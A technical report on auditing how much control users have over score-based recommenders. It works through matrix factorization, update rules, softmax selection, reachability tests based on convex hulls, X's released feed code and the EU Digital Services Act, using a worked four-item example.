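# Auditing user control in recommender systems by testing the scorer, the update rule and the selection policy

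## How a score-based recommender works and what user control over it means

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show each person from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Shops use recommenders for products, streaming services for films and songs, and YouTube and TikTok for the next video. Most rely on past behaviour, so what somebody watched, bought, rated or skipped affects what they are shown next. In principle this gives people some influence over what they see. How much influence they have depends on how the software works, and an auditor can measure it, just as engineers measure how well the software predicts ratings.

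The measurement is easiest to follow in a recommender that scores every item for every user. Such a system has a scorer, a learned model that predicts how much a user will like an item. An update rule revises the scores when the user does something new, and a selection policy uses the scores to choose which items to show.

### Ratings, factors and scores

A score-based recommender starts with a table that has a row for each user, a column for each item, and a rating wherever a user has reacted to an item. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes two kinds of signal. Users give explicit signals, such as Netflix stars and thumbs-up, on purpose. Implicit signals, such as purchases, browsing history and mouse movements, are behavior from which the system infers a preference. An audit can treat either kind as a number. For example, the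 share of a video that someone watched is a rating between 0 and 1.

Most of the table is empty. For example, MovieLens 1M, a public collection of film ratings, covers 6,040 users and 3,706 films. Its roughly one million ratings fill only 4.47% of the cells (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021, *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*).

Matrix factorization is a way to predict the missing entries. It gives each user and each item a list of numbers, called a factor, and predicts a rating by taking the dot product of the two: multiply the first number in one list by the first in the other, do the same for the second numbers and so on, and add up the results. With p for the user's factor and q for the item's, the score is

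s = p · q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

Koren and colleagues illustrate this by placing films on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from serious to escapist, the other from films aimed at women to films aimed at men. A fictitious user called Gus sits near *Dumb and Dumber* and far from *The Color Purple*, so the model predicts that he will love the first and hate the second. A real model learns its dimensions, typically 20 to 100 of them, through training rather than having people define them. Some of these dimensions correspond to nothing a person could name.

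Training means choosing all the factors so as to make this sum, taken over the known ratings r, as small as possible:

Σ [ (r − p · q)² + λ(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²) ]

The squared difference penalises inaccurate predictions. The λ term penalises large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting the quirks of a handful of ratings. Practical systems also add biases for generous users and well-liked items. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average and Joe rates films 0.3 below average, the estimate for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9 before the dot product is added.

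A dot product depends on length as well as direction. It equals the length of the user's factor times the length of the item's factor times the cosine of the angle between them. *Orthogonal Norm Growth in Two-Tower Retrieval* (Atamaniuk, 2026) uses this decomposition to study how popular items gain exposure. For a user at (1, 0), an item at (2, 0) points in the same direction and scores 2. An item at (3, 3) points 45 degrees away but scores 3 because its factor is longer.

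Many platforms now compute factors with two neural networks, one for users and one for items, rather than from a table of ratings, but they still score items with the dot product. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, calls this two-network design "the cornerstone of industrial retrieval". Retrieval is the stage that cuts a huge catalogue down to a shortlist, and the design makes it fast because the system can compute every item's factor in advance. Slower models that process user and item together often re-rank the shortlist, so an audit of the dot-product stage alone will miss their effects.

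### One round, step by step

A small example makes the three parts concrete. An auditor wants to know about four items, called the target items: A with factor (2, 0), B with (0, 2), C with (0.8, 0.8) and D with (−1, −1). The user's factor is (1, 0). The dot products give A a score of 2, B a score of 0, C a score of 0.8 and D a score of −1. (The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, and the example leaves out biases.)

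The user can now rate one more item, E, which has factor (0, 1), and the interface accepts any rating from 0 to 5. E is not a target item, because it is already on the user's screen.

A common update rule, which Koren and colleagues describe for training, moves the user's factor a small step for each rating. Without the penalty term it reads

new p = p + α(r − p · q)q

where q is the factor of the item just rated and α is the step size. The bracket is the prediction error. A rating above the prediction pulls the user's factor in the direction of the item's factor, and a rating below it pushes the other way. Curmei and colleagues use the same step, though the expanded formula in their worked example has a stray minus sign in front of the new rating.

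The predicted rating for E is 0. Suppose the user gives it a 3 and the step size is 0.1. The error is 3, so the user's factor moves by 0.1 × 3 × (0, 1) and lands on (1, 0.3). The scorer then takes the dot products again:

| Target item | Factor | Score before | Score after | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 67.3% | 60.0% |
| B | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.6 | 9.1% | 14.8% |
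| C | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1.04 | 20.3% | 23.0% |
| D | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.3 | 3.3% | 2.2% |

Another way to update the user's factor is to recompute it from scratch as the best fit to all of that user's ratings, old and new, as Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) do in *Recommendations and User Agency*. Both methods hold the item factors fixed during the round. This is a simplification, because when a platform retrains the whole model, the item factors change too, and other users' ratings affect how they change.

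What the user sees depends on the selection policy. The simplest policy, top-1, shows the item with the highest score. It picks A both before and after the user rates E, so the user sees no change. An epsilon-greedy policy usually shows the top item, but with a small probability ε it picks one of the others at random.

The last two columns of the table come from a softmax policy, which draws one item at random and favours high scores:

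probability of item i = exp(βsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βsⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all target items. The parameter β, or sharpness, controls how strongly the policy favors high scores. At β = 0 every item has the same chance of being selected, and as β grows the policy approaches top-1. The table uses β = 1. Under this policy, the rating of E did have an effect, raising B's chance by more than half.

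In Curmei and colleagues' notation for a round, the user takes an action a from a set 𝒜, which contains everything the audit lets a user do. The new scores are φ(a), and the policy π picks from them. Their φ combines the scorer and the update rule. It helps to separate the two in an audit, because a badly placed item factor and a step size that is too small need different fixes. The model excludes some real designs, notably systems that choose a whole page of items jointly.

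### What counts as control

User control is a person's ability to change their recommendations through their own actions. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) defines "user agency" in nearly the same words, and contrasts it with recommendations driven by other people's behaviour or algorithmic profiling.

The definition is about what a user could do. Dean and colleagues ask, for instance, which videos someone might never see "even after a drastic change in viewing behavior". Working out what users could do requires only the recommender and a list of permitted actions, whereas predicting what they will do requires a model of human behaviour, which may be wrong. Because the audit also counts actions nobody would think of, its results are upper limits on users' control. If the best possible action fails to bring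 up an item, no real user can bring it up with the same permitted actions. Even if some clever sequence of ratings would bring up an item, most people may not manage it in practice.

People try to control what recommenders show them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 participants a custom-built music player and told them different things about how it learned their taste. Those told it learned mainly from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told it learned mainly from listening time. Nearly half of the participants said they adjust their behaviour in this way on real platforms, and some ignore songs they enjoy for fear of getting too many similar ones.

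Users have trouble judging whether any of this works. In its review of earlier research, *PILOT* (2025), a study of tools for shaping social media feeds, describes the effect of behavioural signals on later recommendations as often difficult to observe. Asking users whether they feel in control or are satisfied doesn't settle the question either. In the experiments behind *The Illusion of Control* (2018), viewers were more satisfied with a feed that had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, users often blamed themselves, even if the controls functioned at random.

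### Why the usual measurements miss it

*A Comprehensive Survey of Evaluation Techniques for Recommendation Systems* (Jadon and Patil, 2023) covers dozens of ways to evaluate a recommender. Root mean squared error measures accuracy as the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Intra-list diversity is the average dissimilarity between all pairs of items in a list. Catalogue coverage is the share of the catalogue that the system recommended to at least one user over a period.

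All of these measures describe what happened, which isn't enough to show whether users have control. A copy of the example recommender with its step size set to zero gives every item the same score as the original, so it has the same error on past ratings. It also shows the same items, with the same diversity and coverage. Yet a rating of 3 for E lifts B's chance from 9.1% to 14.8% in the original, while no rating will change anything in the copy.

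Tracking accuracy over several months would probably expose the frozen copy, because its predictions would become less accurate. But tracking only tests predictions about actions people actually took. Months of accurate predictions for someone who only watches crime dramas don't show what would happen if that person tried something else.

Coverage can overstate or understate user control. If a system with four users and four items gives each user a different item from the others every day, regardless of what they do, coverage is 100% but no user has any control. If all four users could get any item they liked but they all liked the same one, coverage would be only 25%. Diversity has a similar weakness, because a varied list can be as hard for users to change as a repetitive one.

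Sharma and colleagues put this in causal terms. Metrics such as diversity or average popularity measure associations under the current system, whereas control concerns what the recommender would show if the user behaved differently. To measure control, an auditor has to change the user's actions, in the model or on the platform, and compare the results. Evaluators still rarely do this. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises standard benchmarks for favouring predictive accuracy and neglecting controllability. In one of its tests, with a limit of 200 rounds, even the best method for steering a recommender levelled off at about 55% of the target items.

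### From loan decisions to recommendations

The idea of testing for control came from research on automated decisions about people. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs within their power. Someone denied a loan, for example, may be able to change their income or debt, but not their age. The method searches all permitted changes for the easiest one that flips the decision, such as cutting a debt of $3,250 to $1,000. If no permitted change works, the search proves that the model offers this person no recourse.

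They also showed that accuracy doesn't guarantee recourse. In a version of their example with ten yes-or-no features, only applicants who have all ten are more likely than not to repay, so the most accurate rule possible approves them and rejects everyone else. If applicants can't change one of the features, anyone who lacks it is rejected whatever they do about the other nine.

Dean and colleagues adapted the idea to recommenders. A loan decision has two outcomes, while a recommender has as many as there are items in the catalogue. It would be unrealistic to work out which actions would lead each user to each item, and most users will never hear of most items anyway. So they asked only whether an item is reachable for a user, meaning that some permitted action would cause the system to recommend it. A user's recourse is the share of unseen items that the user can reach, and the catalogue's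 availability is the share of items that the system could recommend to at least one possible user.

This yes-or-no version suits a policy like top-1. Under softmax, every item has a nonzero chance of being recommended, so Curmei and colleagues asked how probable a user can make an item rather than whether the user can get it. Meanwhile, research on recourse developed separately. For example, *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) builds the set of all inputs a person could attain and checks a model's output on them, which works for any kind of model.

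Curmei and colleagues think recommenders should let users alter their inputs to get a particular output, because the purpose of such a system is to adapt to its user. In much of machine learning, engineers treat people who do this as attackers and try to make models resist them. Curmei and colleagues' view seems right as long as users can change only their own recommendations. It is harder to accept when one person's ratings alter what somebody else sees, which is why Sharma and colleagues also measure stability against other users' actions.

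The user in the example has a factor of (1, 0), and the recommender puts A first. The user can only try to change this by rating E between 0 and 5, and a rating of 3 left A on top. A higher rating, a larger step size or a different selection policy might get B or C recommended, or the position of the factors might make that impossible.

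## Setting up the audit: actions, access and standards

The example specifies the permitted action, the target items and the update rule. On a real platform, an auditor has to find or choose all of these and decide how much control is enough. It helps to do this before measuring anything, because several of the choices can determine whether the same recommender passes or fails.

### Finding the three parts in a real system

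The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind "For You", its main feed. Twitter first released code in March 2023. X released a rewritten system on January 20, 2026, in a new repository under the name xai-org, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A much fuller release on August 13, 2026 added the ranking weights X uses in production, the filtering code and the code that trains the model, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) on the Russian site SecurityLab.

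In a May 2026 overview of the repository, X (2026) describes what happens when someone opens the feed. The system loads the person's recent actions and the list of accounts they follow. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from those accounts. Another, called Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts by taking dot products between factors that two neural networks compute. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted words.

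Next comes a transformer, the kind of neural network that chatbots run on. It takes the person's recent actions as input and predicts how likely they are to like each remaining post, reply to it, share it, mute its author and so on. The May overview lists 15 such predictions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty. The system combines them into one number:

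score = Σ weight × probability of the action

A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. "Not interested" has a weight of −43.2 and reporting the post −234. Suppose the model predicts a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply, a 0.1% chance of a copied link and a 0.05% chance of "Not interested" (invented figures). The score is 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.0216 = 0.0734. If the predicted chance of "Not interested" rises to 0.2%, the score drops to 0.0086.

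The weights X published multiply the model's predictions about what one viewer will do. The model predicts a report more than a thousand times less often than a like, so the weight on reports has to be large for them to matter at all. When the weights came out, some people divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a correction to the code the next day. For an audit, this means that pressing "Not interested" has no fixed effect. Its effect depends on how much it changes the model's later predictions, which the weights don't show. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* took the heavy weight on negative feedback in Twitter's first release as good news, since people could improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. This works only if marking one post changes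 the predictions for similar posts.

After the sum, the system multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the person doesn't follow by 0.75. It also reduces the scores of additional posts by the same author, to 62.5% for the second post and 43.75% for the third, with a floor of 25%. A further step spreads out similar posts. The system selects 50 posts, a last safety check removes some, and 35 reach the screen.

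One way to divide these steps is to assign those that depend only on the user and the post to the scorer, and those that depend on the other candidate posts to the selection policy. X's design suits this rule because one candidate post can't affect the transformer's score for another. The scorer then consists of the transformer, the weighted sum and the 0.75 discount. The selection policy consists of the author penalty, the spreading-out step and the cut to 50, and it works much like top-1 with more places and little randomness. Phoenix's search is also a scorer, and it runs earlier. The transformer doesn't score posts that the search leaves out, so an audit of the ranking stage alone would miss them.

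The update rule is harder to spot because the overview has no formula like the one that moved the example user's factor. A new like is added to the person's history, and the transformer uses the longer history the next time it makes predictions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the system also keeps a learned representation of each user, so it doesn't rely only on recent actions. Presumably that representation changes only when X retrains the model.

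For 180 seconds after a request, the system can reuse posts it has already scored. An auditor who likes a post and refreshes the feed a minute later may therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that the update rule does nothing.

### What published code leaves out

For an audit of control, the August release is most useful for testing the selection policy. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, lists what X held back: the live model's trained weights and search indexes, several safety thresholds, the instructions given to the models that classify posts, and the code that builds a user's action history. An anonymous guide is weak evidence, but the official overview supports its account of the model. The trained version in the May release was a miniature with two layers. An auditor can run it or train another with X's code, but neither would show how much control people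 have in the live system.

The missing history code is the most serious gap, because without it an auditor can't be sure which actions reach the model. For example, the ranking weights show that the system predicts how many seconds someone will spend on a post and adds 0.004 to the score for each predicted second, but not whether the time they spent on earlier posts goes into the history.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found similar gaps in X's older repository, which X last updated in September 2025. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through roughly 615,000 lines of code, recording every point where the code relied on something outside the release. They found 13, including the main ranking model and a set of 30 ranking weights that all default to 0 until X's servers supply the real values. The August 2026 release closed a gap of this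 kind in the newer repository, so outsiders can now check the weighted sum, but not the trained model that supplies its inputs.

A release can also include code that the live system doesn't use. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying, "Blue-verified" authors by 4 for people who follow them and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that by 2025 these boosts had either disappeared or remained in code that no longer runs. An auditor who tested them would be testing a mechanism that doesn't affect users. Their remedy is to check first whether the live feed calls a piece of code, and to exclude it if not.

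Even then, outsiders can't confirm that the published code is what X runs. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, promised on July 15, 2026, to open the whole codebase and invite outside reviewers to compare it with the running system. His earlier promises are a reason for caution. In 2023 he said the public code would keep up with changes to the feed. Social Media Today writes that X never updated it, while Bekavac and Mayer count two substantive updates in about two and a half years, for an algorithm that Musk said would change every 24 to 48 hours.

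### Choosing what the user may do

X's users can like, reply, repost, follow, mute, block and press "Not interested", among other things. Some of these actions work through fixed rules. If someone mutes a word, the filter removes posts containing it no matter what the model predicts. Following an account makes its posts available through Thunder and exempts its original posts from the 0.75 discount. It also exempts the account from 26 safety checks that apply to accounts the user doesn't follow, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Liking a post or pressing "Not interested", by contrast, works mainly by changing the model's predictions.

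An audit should report these effects separately. Otherwise a platform with an unresponsive model and a good mute button would appear to give people plenty of control, when they could only remove things. Following brings in new posts, but only from accounts the person has already found.

Curmei and colleagues compared three kinds of action set for a system that learns from ratings. History edits let the user change K of their past ratings. Future edits let the user rate K new items that the auditor picks at random. Next K lets the user rate the K items the recommender would show next. All three can make a recommender look better than it is.

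Many interfaces don't let users edit their history, so an audit that includes history edits can overstate users' control. On a service that records viewing automatically, users could change their history only by deleting records one at a time, if the service allows it at all. An auditor should include only the history edits that the interface lets users make.

Random new items are a subtler problem, because the audit then assumes that users come across things the recommender didn't choose, and whether they can is what the audit is supposed to find out. In the example, E is such an item. Its score for the user is 0, so a system that shows its best predictions would be unlikely to offer it. Suppose the auditor lets the user rate three items with E's factor, (0, 1), instead of one. Three ratings of 5 move the user's factor to (1, 1.5), so B scores 3, A still scores 2, and top-1 shows B. With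 the same recommender but only one such item, even a rating of 5 leaves A on top.

Next K is closer to an ordinary session. In the example, the next item is A, with factor (2, 0). Rating it changes only the first number in the user's factor, so B's score stays at 0 whatever the rating. This test is stricter than rating E, and probably fairer. The test becomes too lenient when K is larger than the number of items people look at. X shows up to 35 posts per request, so 35 is a sensible limit for K in an audit of a single visit.

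The range of each action also matters. Some of Curmei and colleagues' proofs that a user can bring an item to the top assume that ratings can be arbitrarily large. In the example, a rating above 10 for E would put B first, but the interface's maximum is 5, so those proofs don't apply. In their experiments, Curmei and colleagues kept ratings within the range of the data, 1 to 5 for films and 0 to 10 for music and news.

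When auditors can choose the action set, Next K with a realistic K is the best main test. Random new items are worth running as a comparison. If users do much better with random items, the recommender could respond to new interests but rarely gives people a chance to show any. The effect of the action set also depends on the type of model.

### Choosing the target items

The choice of target items determines what counts as success. Curmei and colleagues always excluded the items the user was rating, as the example does with E. Otherwise an audit could count an item being recommended after the user rated it highly as a success. For films they also excluded everything the user had already seen, but for music and news they kept familiar items, since people return to the same artists and subjects.

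Counting familiar items toward discovery makes sense for music, but it raises the scores of recommenders that keep serving the same things. A user who can get only thirty artists, all of whom they already know, may still have a high discovery score. Counting known and unknown items separately solves this problem.

The results also depend on what counts as an item. Curmei and colleagues grouped 40,000 news articles into 247 subcategories and treated each subcategory as one item, which made the computation manageable. But a user who can reach a subcategory might still be unable to reach most of the articles or publishers in it. On X, single posts make poor targets because they expire. Antipov reports a cutoff of 48 hours, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds different age limits for different sources of posts. Accounts or topics are better targets for a test that runs over several days.

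The results also depend on which stage the auditor takes the targets from. X's system collects a few thousand candidate posts per request and ranks them. If the auditor uses only these candidates as targets, the audit leaves out the posts that Phoenix's search never finds, which may be the ones users have the least chance of seeing.

An auditor also has to decide how to treat posts that a platform withholds on purpose. Few people would fault a recommender because no user can get it to recommend malicious links. But X removes strangers' posts from recommendations using a spam detector tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so it also catches harmless posts. An auditor who excludes every post labelled as spam will miss the harmless ones, so it is better to keep labelled posts in their own group and report the result for that group separately.

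If there are too many items to test, the auditor can test a random sample but should draw it before seeing any results. Curmei and colleagues sampled both users and targets.

### What different kinds of access can prove

An auditor with a copy of the whole system can calculate the best possible action when the scores are affine in the ratings, which means each score equals a constant plus a fixed multiple of each rating. In the example, B's score is 0.2 times the rating of E. Curmei and colleagues showed that, for a system like this with a softmax policy, finding the action that most raises an item's chance of being selected is a convex optimisation problem. Standard software can solve such problems without stopping at a second-best answer.

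Because a transformer isn't affine, even an auditor with full access to X's live model would have to search through possible histories and might miss the one that works. Trying every possibility is feasible only for small action sets. If a user can like, ignore or reject each of ten posts, there are 59,049 combinations. With 35 posts, there are about 50 million billion.

Other auditors can only send queries, which means submitting a made-up history and getting back scores or a list of recommendations. Those with no cooperation from the platform have to run accounts on it and compare what appears. A successful search means much the same at every level, since the action that worked is the proof, although with live accounts the auditor has to repeat the test to rule out chance. The levels differ in what a failed search proves:

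| Access | What the auditor can do | What it means if no action works |
|---|---|---|
| Full model with affine scores | Calculate the best permitted action | The user has no way to reach the item |
| Full model with a transformer, or queries only | Test many invented histories | The item may still be reachable, unless the auditor tried every combination |
| Published code without the trained model | Read the filters and fixed multipliers | A filter may rule the item out, but the learned part remains unknown |
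| Accounts on the live platform | Carry out scripted actions and compare feeds | The actions tried had no visible effect |

An auditor with only queries or accounts should therefore report what was tried, such as "We tried 500 histories and none worked," rather than call an item unreachable. But outside accounts, unlike the other kinds of access, test the system that people actually use, including any parts the company forgot to mention or chose not to publish.

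### What European law requires

The main law on these matters is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. It also requires platforms that offer several options to let users switch between them at any time. Articles 38 and 40 apply to very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

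Under Article 40, regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender works. Vetted researchers can obtain non-public data if they need it to assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or children. Bekavac and Mayer note that the article neither mentions source code nor rules it out.

The law gives auditors a way to get evidence, but none of these articles sets a minimum level of user control as this report defines it. A platform could satisfy Article 38 with a single switch to an unpersonalised feed, even if nothing a user did in the personalised feed had any effect.

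To use Article 40, researchers would have to connect user control to a systemic risk. They might ask, for instance, whether teenagers who have watched a lot of content about dieting can get it out of their feeds. It would also help to name exactly what they need. Bekavac and Mayer treat their list of 13 gaps as a starting point for such requests. For an audit of control on X, researchers would first request the trained model and the code that builds the action history.

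In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA. One was a failure to give researchers access to data. The others concerned X's advertising archive and the design of its paid blue checkmark, which the Commission had called deceptive in preliminary findings in July 2024. Neither the fine nor those findings dealt with how X ranks posts. The Commission has also opened a formal investigation into the risks of deploying in the EU Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI.

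### Setting the pass mark

No legal standard applies, so auditors have to set their own. Curmei and colleagues' discovery measure counts a target item as available to the user if its chance of being shown is above a threshold. They suggest a threshold of one divided by the number of target items, which is the chance each item would have if the recommender picked among them at random. In the example, that is 25%.

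Under the softmax policy with β = 1, a rating of 5 for E raises B's chance from 9.1% to 19.9% and C's from 20.3% to 24.3%. No permitted rating raises either chance further. With a threshold of 25%, only A qualifies, so the user's discovery is 25%, the same as when the user does nothing. If the auditor lowers the threshold to 15%, B and C also qualify, and discovery rises to 75%. An auditor who picks the threshold after seeing these numbers can therefore choose which discovery figure to report.

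The random-choice threshold also becomes easier to meet as the number of targets grows. With 3,000 target items it is about 0.03%, and few people would say that an item with a 0.04% chance of appearing was within a user's reach. A fixed threshold may make more sense for a large catalogue. In one chart, Curmei and colleagues marked items that a user could give more than a 5% chance of appearing.

A recommender that picks at random from four items gives each a 25% chance, which passes any lower threshold even though nothing the user does changes that chance. Measuring lift as well would catch this problem, because every item's lift is 1. But lift alone can also mislead, as Curmei and colleagues noticed at high values of β. An item whose chance rises from 0.001% to 0.1% has a lift of 100, yet the user will almost certainly never see it. A sound pass mark therefore combines the two measures,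 such as a chance of at least 5% and a lift of at least 2. In the example, B passes with a lift of 2.2 and C fails with 1.2.

The auditor should also limit the user's effort, which can be measured in reactions, sessions or time. In the example, putting B first under top-1 takes three high ratings of items like E, so B passes with a limit of three and fails with a limit of one. There is no agreed limit, but one based on a single ordinary visit is easier to defend than one of several hundred reactions. Showing results for a few limits lets readers apply their own.

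A comparison system helps the auditor interpret the results. If users can bring 30% of target items above the threshold, that may be good or bad, depending on what other designs achieve. The auditor could compare the recommender with an older version of itself, or with a copy whose update rule is switched off. Article 38 requires very large platforms in the EU to offer a feed without profiling, which is another useful comparison because it shouldn't respond to what a person has liked or watched. If someone's actions change the personalised feed no more than the unprofiled one, personalisation isn't giving that person control.

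### Possible actions and likely ones

The audit assumes that users take the best action permitted to them, so a recommender might pass even if almost all of its users remain stuck.

The alternative is to measure the average outcome, which Curmei and colleagues call expected reachability. For each permitted action, the auditor multiplies the probability that a user takes it by the item's chance of being shown afterwards, then adds up the results. The drawback is that the total depends on assumptions about users' behaviour as well as on the recommender. If one in ten people in the example user's position rates E at 5 and the rest do nothing, B's average chance of being shown is 10.2%. If half of them rate E at 5, it is 14.5%, even though the recommender is the same. Maximum reachability is 19.9% in both cases, and the average cannot exceed it under any assumption about behaviour.

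That answers the critic only when an item fails. A tight effort limit makes a pass more meaningful because it excludes the long, elaborate sequences that people are least likely to attempt. The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues showed that people do act strategically, but the researchers had told participants how the system learned. In ordinary life, people have to guess. The claim about 468 likes was wrong, yet it spread among people who had X's actual weights in front of them. Users who plan their behaviour around a mistaken theory may do no better than those who don't plan at all.

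An auditor can better estimate how much control people have in practice, without modelling their behaviour, by testing a few simple strategies alongside the best one. For someone who wants more jazz, a simple strategy could be to like every jazz track that appears and skip everything else. If the best strategy gives jazz a 40% chance of being recommended and the simple one gives it 35%, most people who try will probably succeed. If the simple one gives it only 3%, hardly anyone will find the control that exists.

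## Testing the scorer for items that nobody can be shown

Some items can't be shown to anyone, whatever they do, because no user factor would rank those items first. An auditor can find these items from the item factors alone, without a list of permitted actions or any knowledge of the update rule. This test takes the least work, so it makes sense to run it first. The auditor then doesn't have to work out what a particular user would need to do to get an item that no user could be shown.

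### Why C can never come first

In the example, top-1 shows A to the user at (1, 0). Someone at (0, 1) gets B. Someone at (−1, −1), who would dislike A and B, gets D. Nobody gets C, because its factor is a mixture of the other three:

0.45 × (2, 0) + 0.45 × (0, 2) + 0.1 × (−1, −1) = (0.8, 0.8)

Since a score is a dot product, C's score for any user p is the same mixture of the other scores:

p · C = 0.45(p · A) + 0.45(p · B) + 0.1(p · D)

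The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average, and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. So whatever p is, at least one of A, B and D scores as high as C. C comes closest to winning at p = (0, 0), where all four items score 0.

On a map of the factors, C lies inside the triangle with corners A, B and D. For a larger catalogue, the triangle becomes the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every item factor. In two dimensions, its outline is a rubber band stretched around the points. Dean and colleagues proved that the items available under top-1 are exactly the corners of this hull. Any other item is a weighted average of corners, so the argument about C applies to it. Each corner lies further out than every other item in some direction, and a user whose factor points that way gets it first. For D, one such direction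 is (−1, −1).

The proof uses a standard fact about linear inequalities. Either some user factor gives the item a higher score than every rival, or the item's factor is a weighted average of the rivals' factors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, but never both. An auditor can therefore support each verdict with the user factor or the weights, which anyone can check with a few multiplications.

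The weights have to add up to exactly 1. The definition of the hull in the body of the paper lets them add up to less, which seems to be a slip, since the proof in the appendix doesn't. In the example, the looser definition would mean that A and B alone rule out C, because 0.4A + 0.4B is also (0.8, 0.8). But if D left the catalogue, a user at (−1, −1) would get C first, with a score of −1.6 against −2 for A and B. So C is unavailable partly because of D, an item few people would want. Removing D would make little difference, though, since C would then come first only for people who dislike everything on offer.

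With one dimension the factors lie on a line, which has two ends, so at most two items are available under top-1. With two or more dimensions there is no such cap, since any number of points on a circle are all corners of their hull. The number of dimensions still limits how many rankings users can produce. In the example, users can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orders of four items. For each pair of items, a line through the origin separates users who prefer one from users who prefer the other. Four items make six pairs, and the six lines cut the map into 12 wedges, each with its own order. The 12 missing orders include all six that start with C. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, proved that with n items and d dimensions, users can produce at most n^min(K, 2d) different ranked lists of K items.

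### The fast test

An auditor can check one item exactly under top-1 by using a linear-programming solver to look for a user factor that satisfies one inequality per rival item. With N places on the screen, the item only has to outscore all but N − 1 of its rivals, whichever those are. The number of inequalities then grows roughly as the catalogue size to the power N. Dean and colleagues consider this too much computation for even five places when the catalogue has tens of thousands of items.

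Their shortcut tries a single user for each item, the one whose factor equals the item's own. It works as follows:

1. Compute the item's squared length. This is the score the item gets from that user.
2. Compute the dot product of the item's factor with every other item's factor. These are the rivals' scores.
3. Find the Nth largest of the rivals' scores.
4. If the squared length is larger, the item makes the top N for this user, so the item is available.

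Dean and colleagues call an item that passes "aligned-reachable". With one place, N = 1, the example gives these results:

| Item | Squared length | Largest dot product with another item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.6 (with C) | passes |
| B | 4 | 1.6 (with C) | passes |
| C | 1.28 | 1.6 (with A and with B) | fails |
| D | 2 | −1.6 (with C) | passes |

Three of the four items pass the test, so the measured availability is 75%. This is the true figure here because the mixture already rules out C.

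In general, the test gives only a lower bound on the number of available items. An item that passes is available, because the calculation identifies a user who gets it, but an item that fails may still be available to a user the test didn't check. Suppose the catalogue also contained an item F at (1.2, 0.9). Its squared length is 2.25 and its dot product with A is 2.4, so it fails. Yet a user at (1, 1) gets F first, with a score of 2.1 against 2 for A and B.

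In the original example, the test understates availability once the screen has two places. C's second-highest rival also scores 1.6, because A and B tie, so C fails the test again. But a user at (1, 0.2) gives A a score of 2, C 0.96, B 0.4 and D −1.2, and so sees C in second place. True availability is now 100%, while the test gives 75%. The hull doesn't determine which items can be shown when there is more than one place either. Ohsaka and Togashi give a similar example, in which an item inside the hull comes second for a user whose vector points in exactly the item's direction. They leave open exactly which lists are possible.

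For top-1, an auditor can get an exact answer instead of a lower bound. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for words that a language model can never rank first, which is the same problem in another setting. Their search also starts at the item's own factor. If a rival wins there, the search reflects the user factor across the line where the two items tie, and tries again. For F, one move is enough, from (1.2, 0.9) to about (1.03, 1.09), where F scores 2.22, B 2.17 and A 2.07. If the item still hasn't ranked first after 2,500 moves, the linear program determines whether it can. Checking 150 models this way took three days on a 12-core processor, so computing time is no great obstacle.

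### Items the user has already seen

Many recommenders leave out items a user has already seen, which frees places for others. Once the user at (1, 0.2) has seen A, for example, top-1 shows C. To account for this when auditing a screen with N places, Dean and colleagues run the test with N + N_h places, where N_h is the most items a user has seen. An item that no user could get into that longer list will never appear on the screen for these users.

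The adjustment makes the test lenient. Suppose the screen has five places and a film ranks 80th for the user most suited to it. The film passes a test with 105 places, but that user will see it only after watching at least 75 of the 79 films ranked above it.

Lists of related items work in a similar way, because they leave out the item the user is looking at. In *Improving Reachability and Navigability in Recommender Systems*, Lamprecht, Strohmaier and Helic (2015) used "reachability" to mean whether someone can get from one item to another by clicking recommendations, which differs from its sense here. They linked each of 3,640 films to its most similar films, did the same for 3,640 books, and found that 20% to 40% of the items lay outside the largest connected group.

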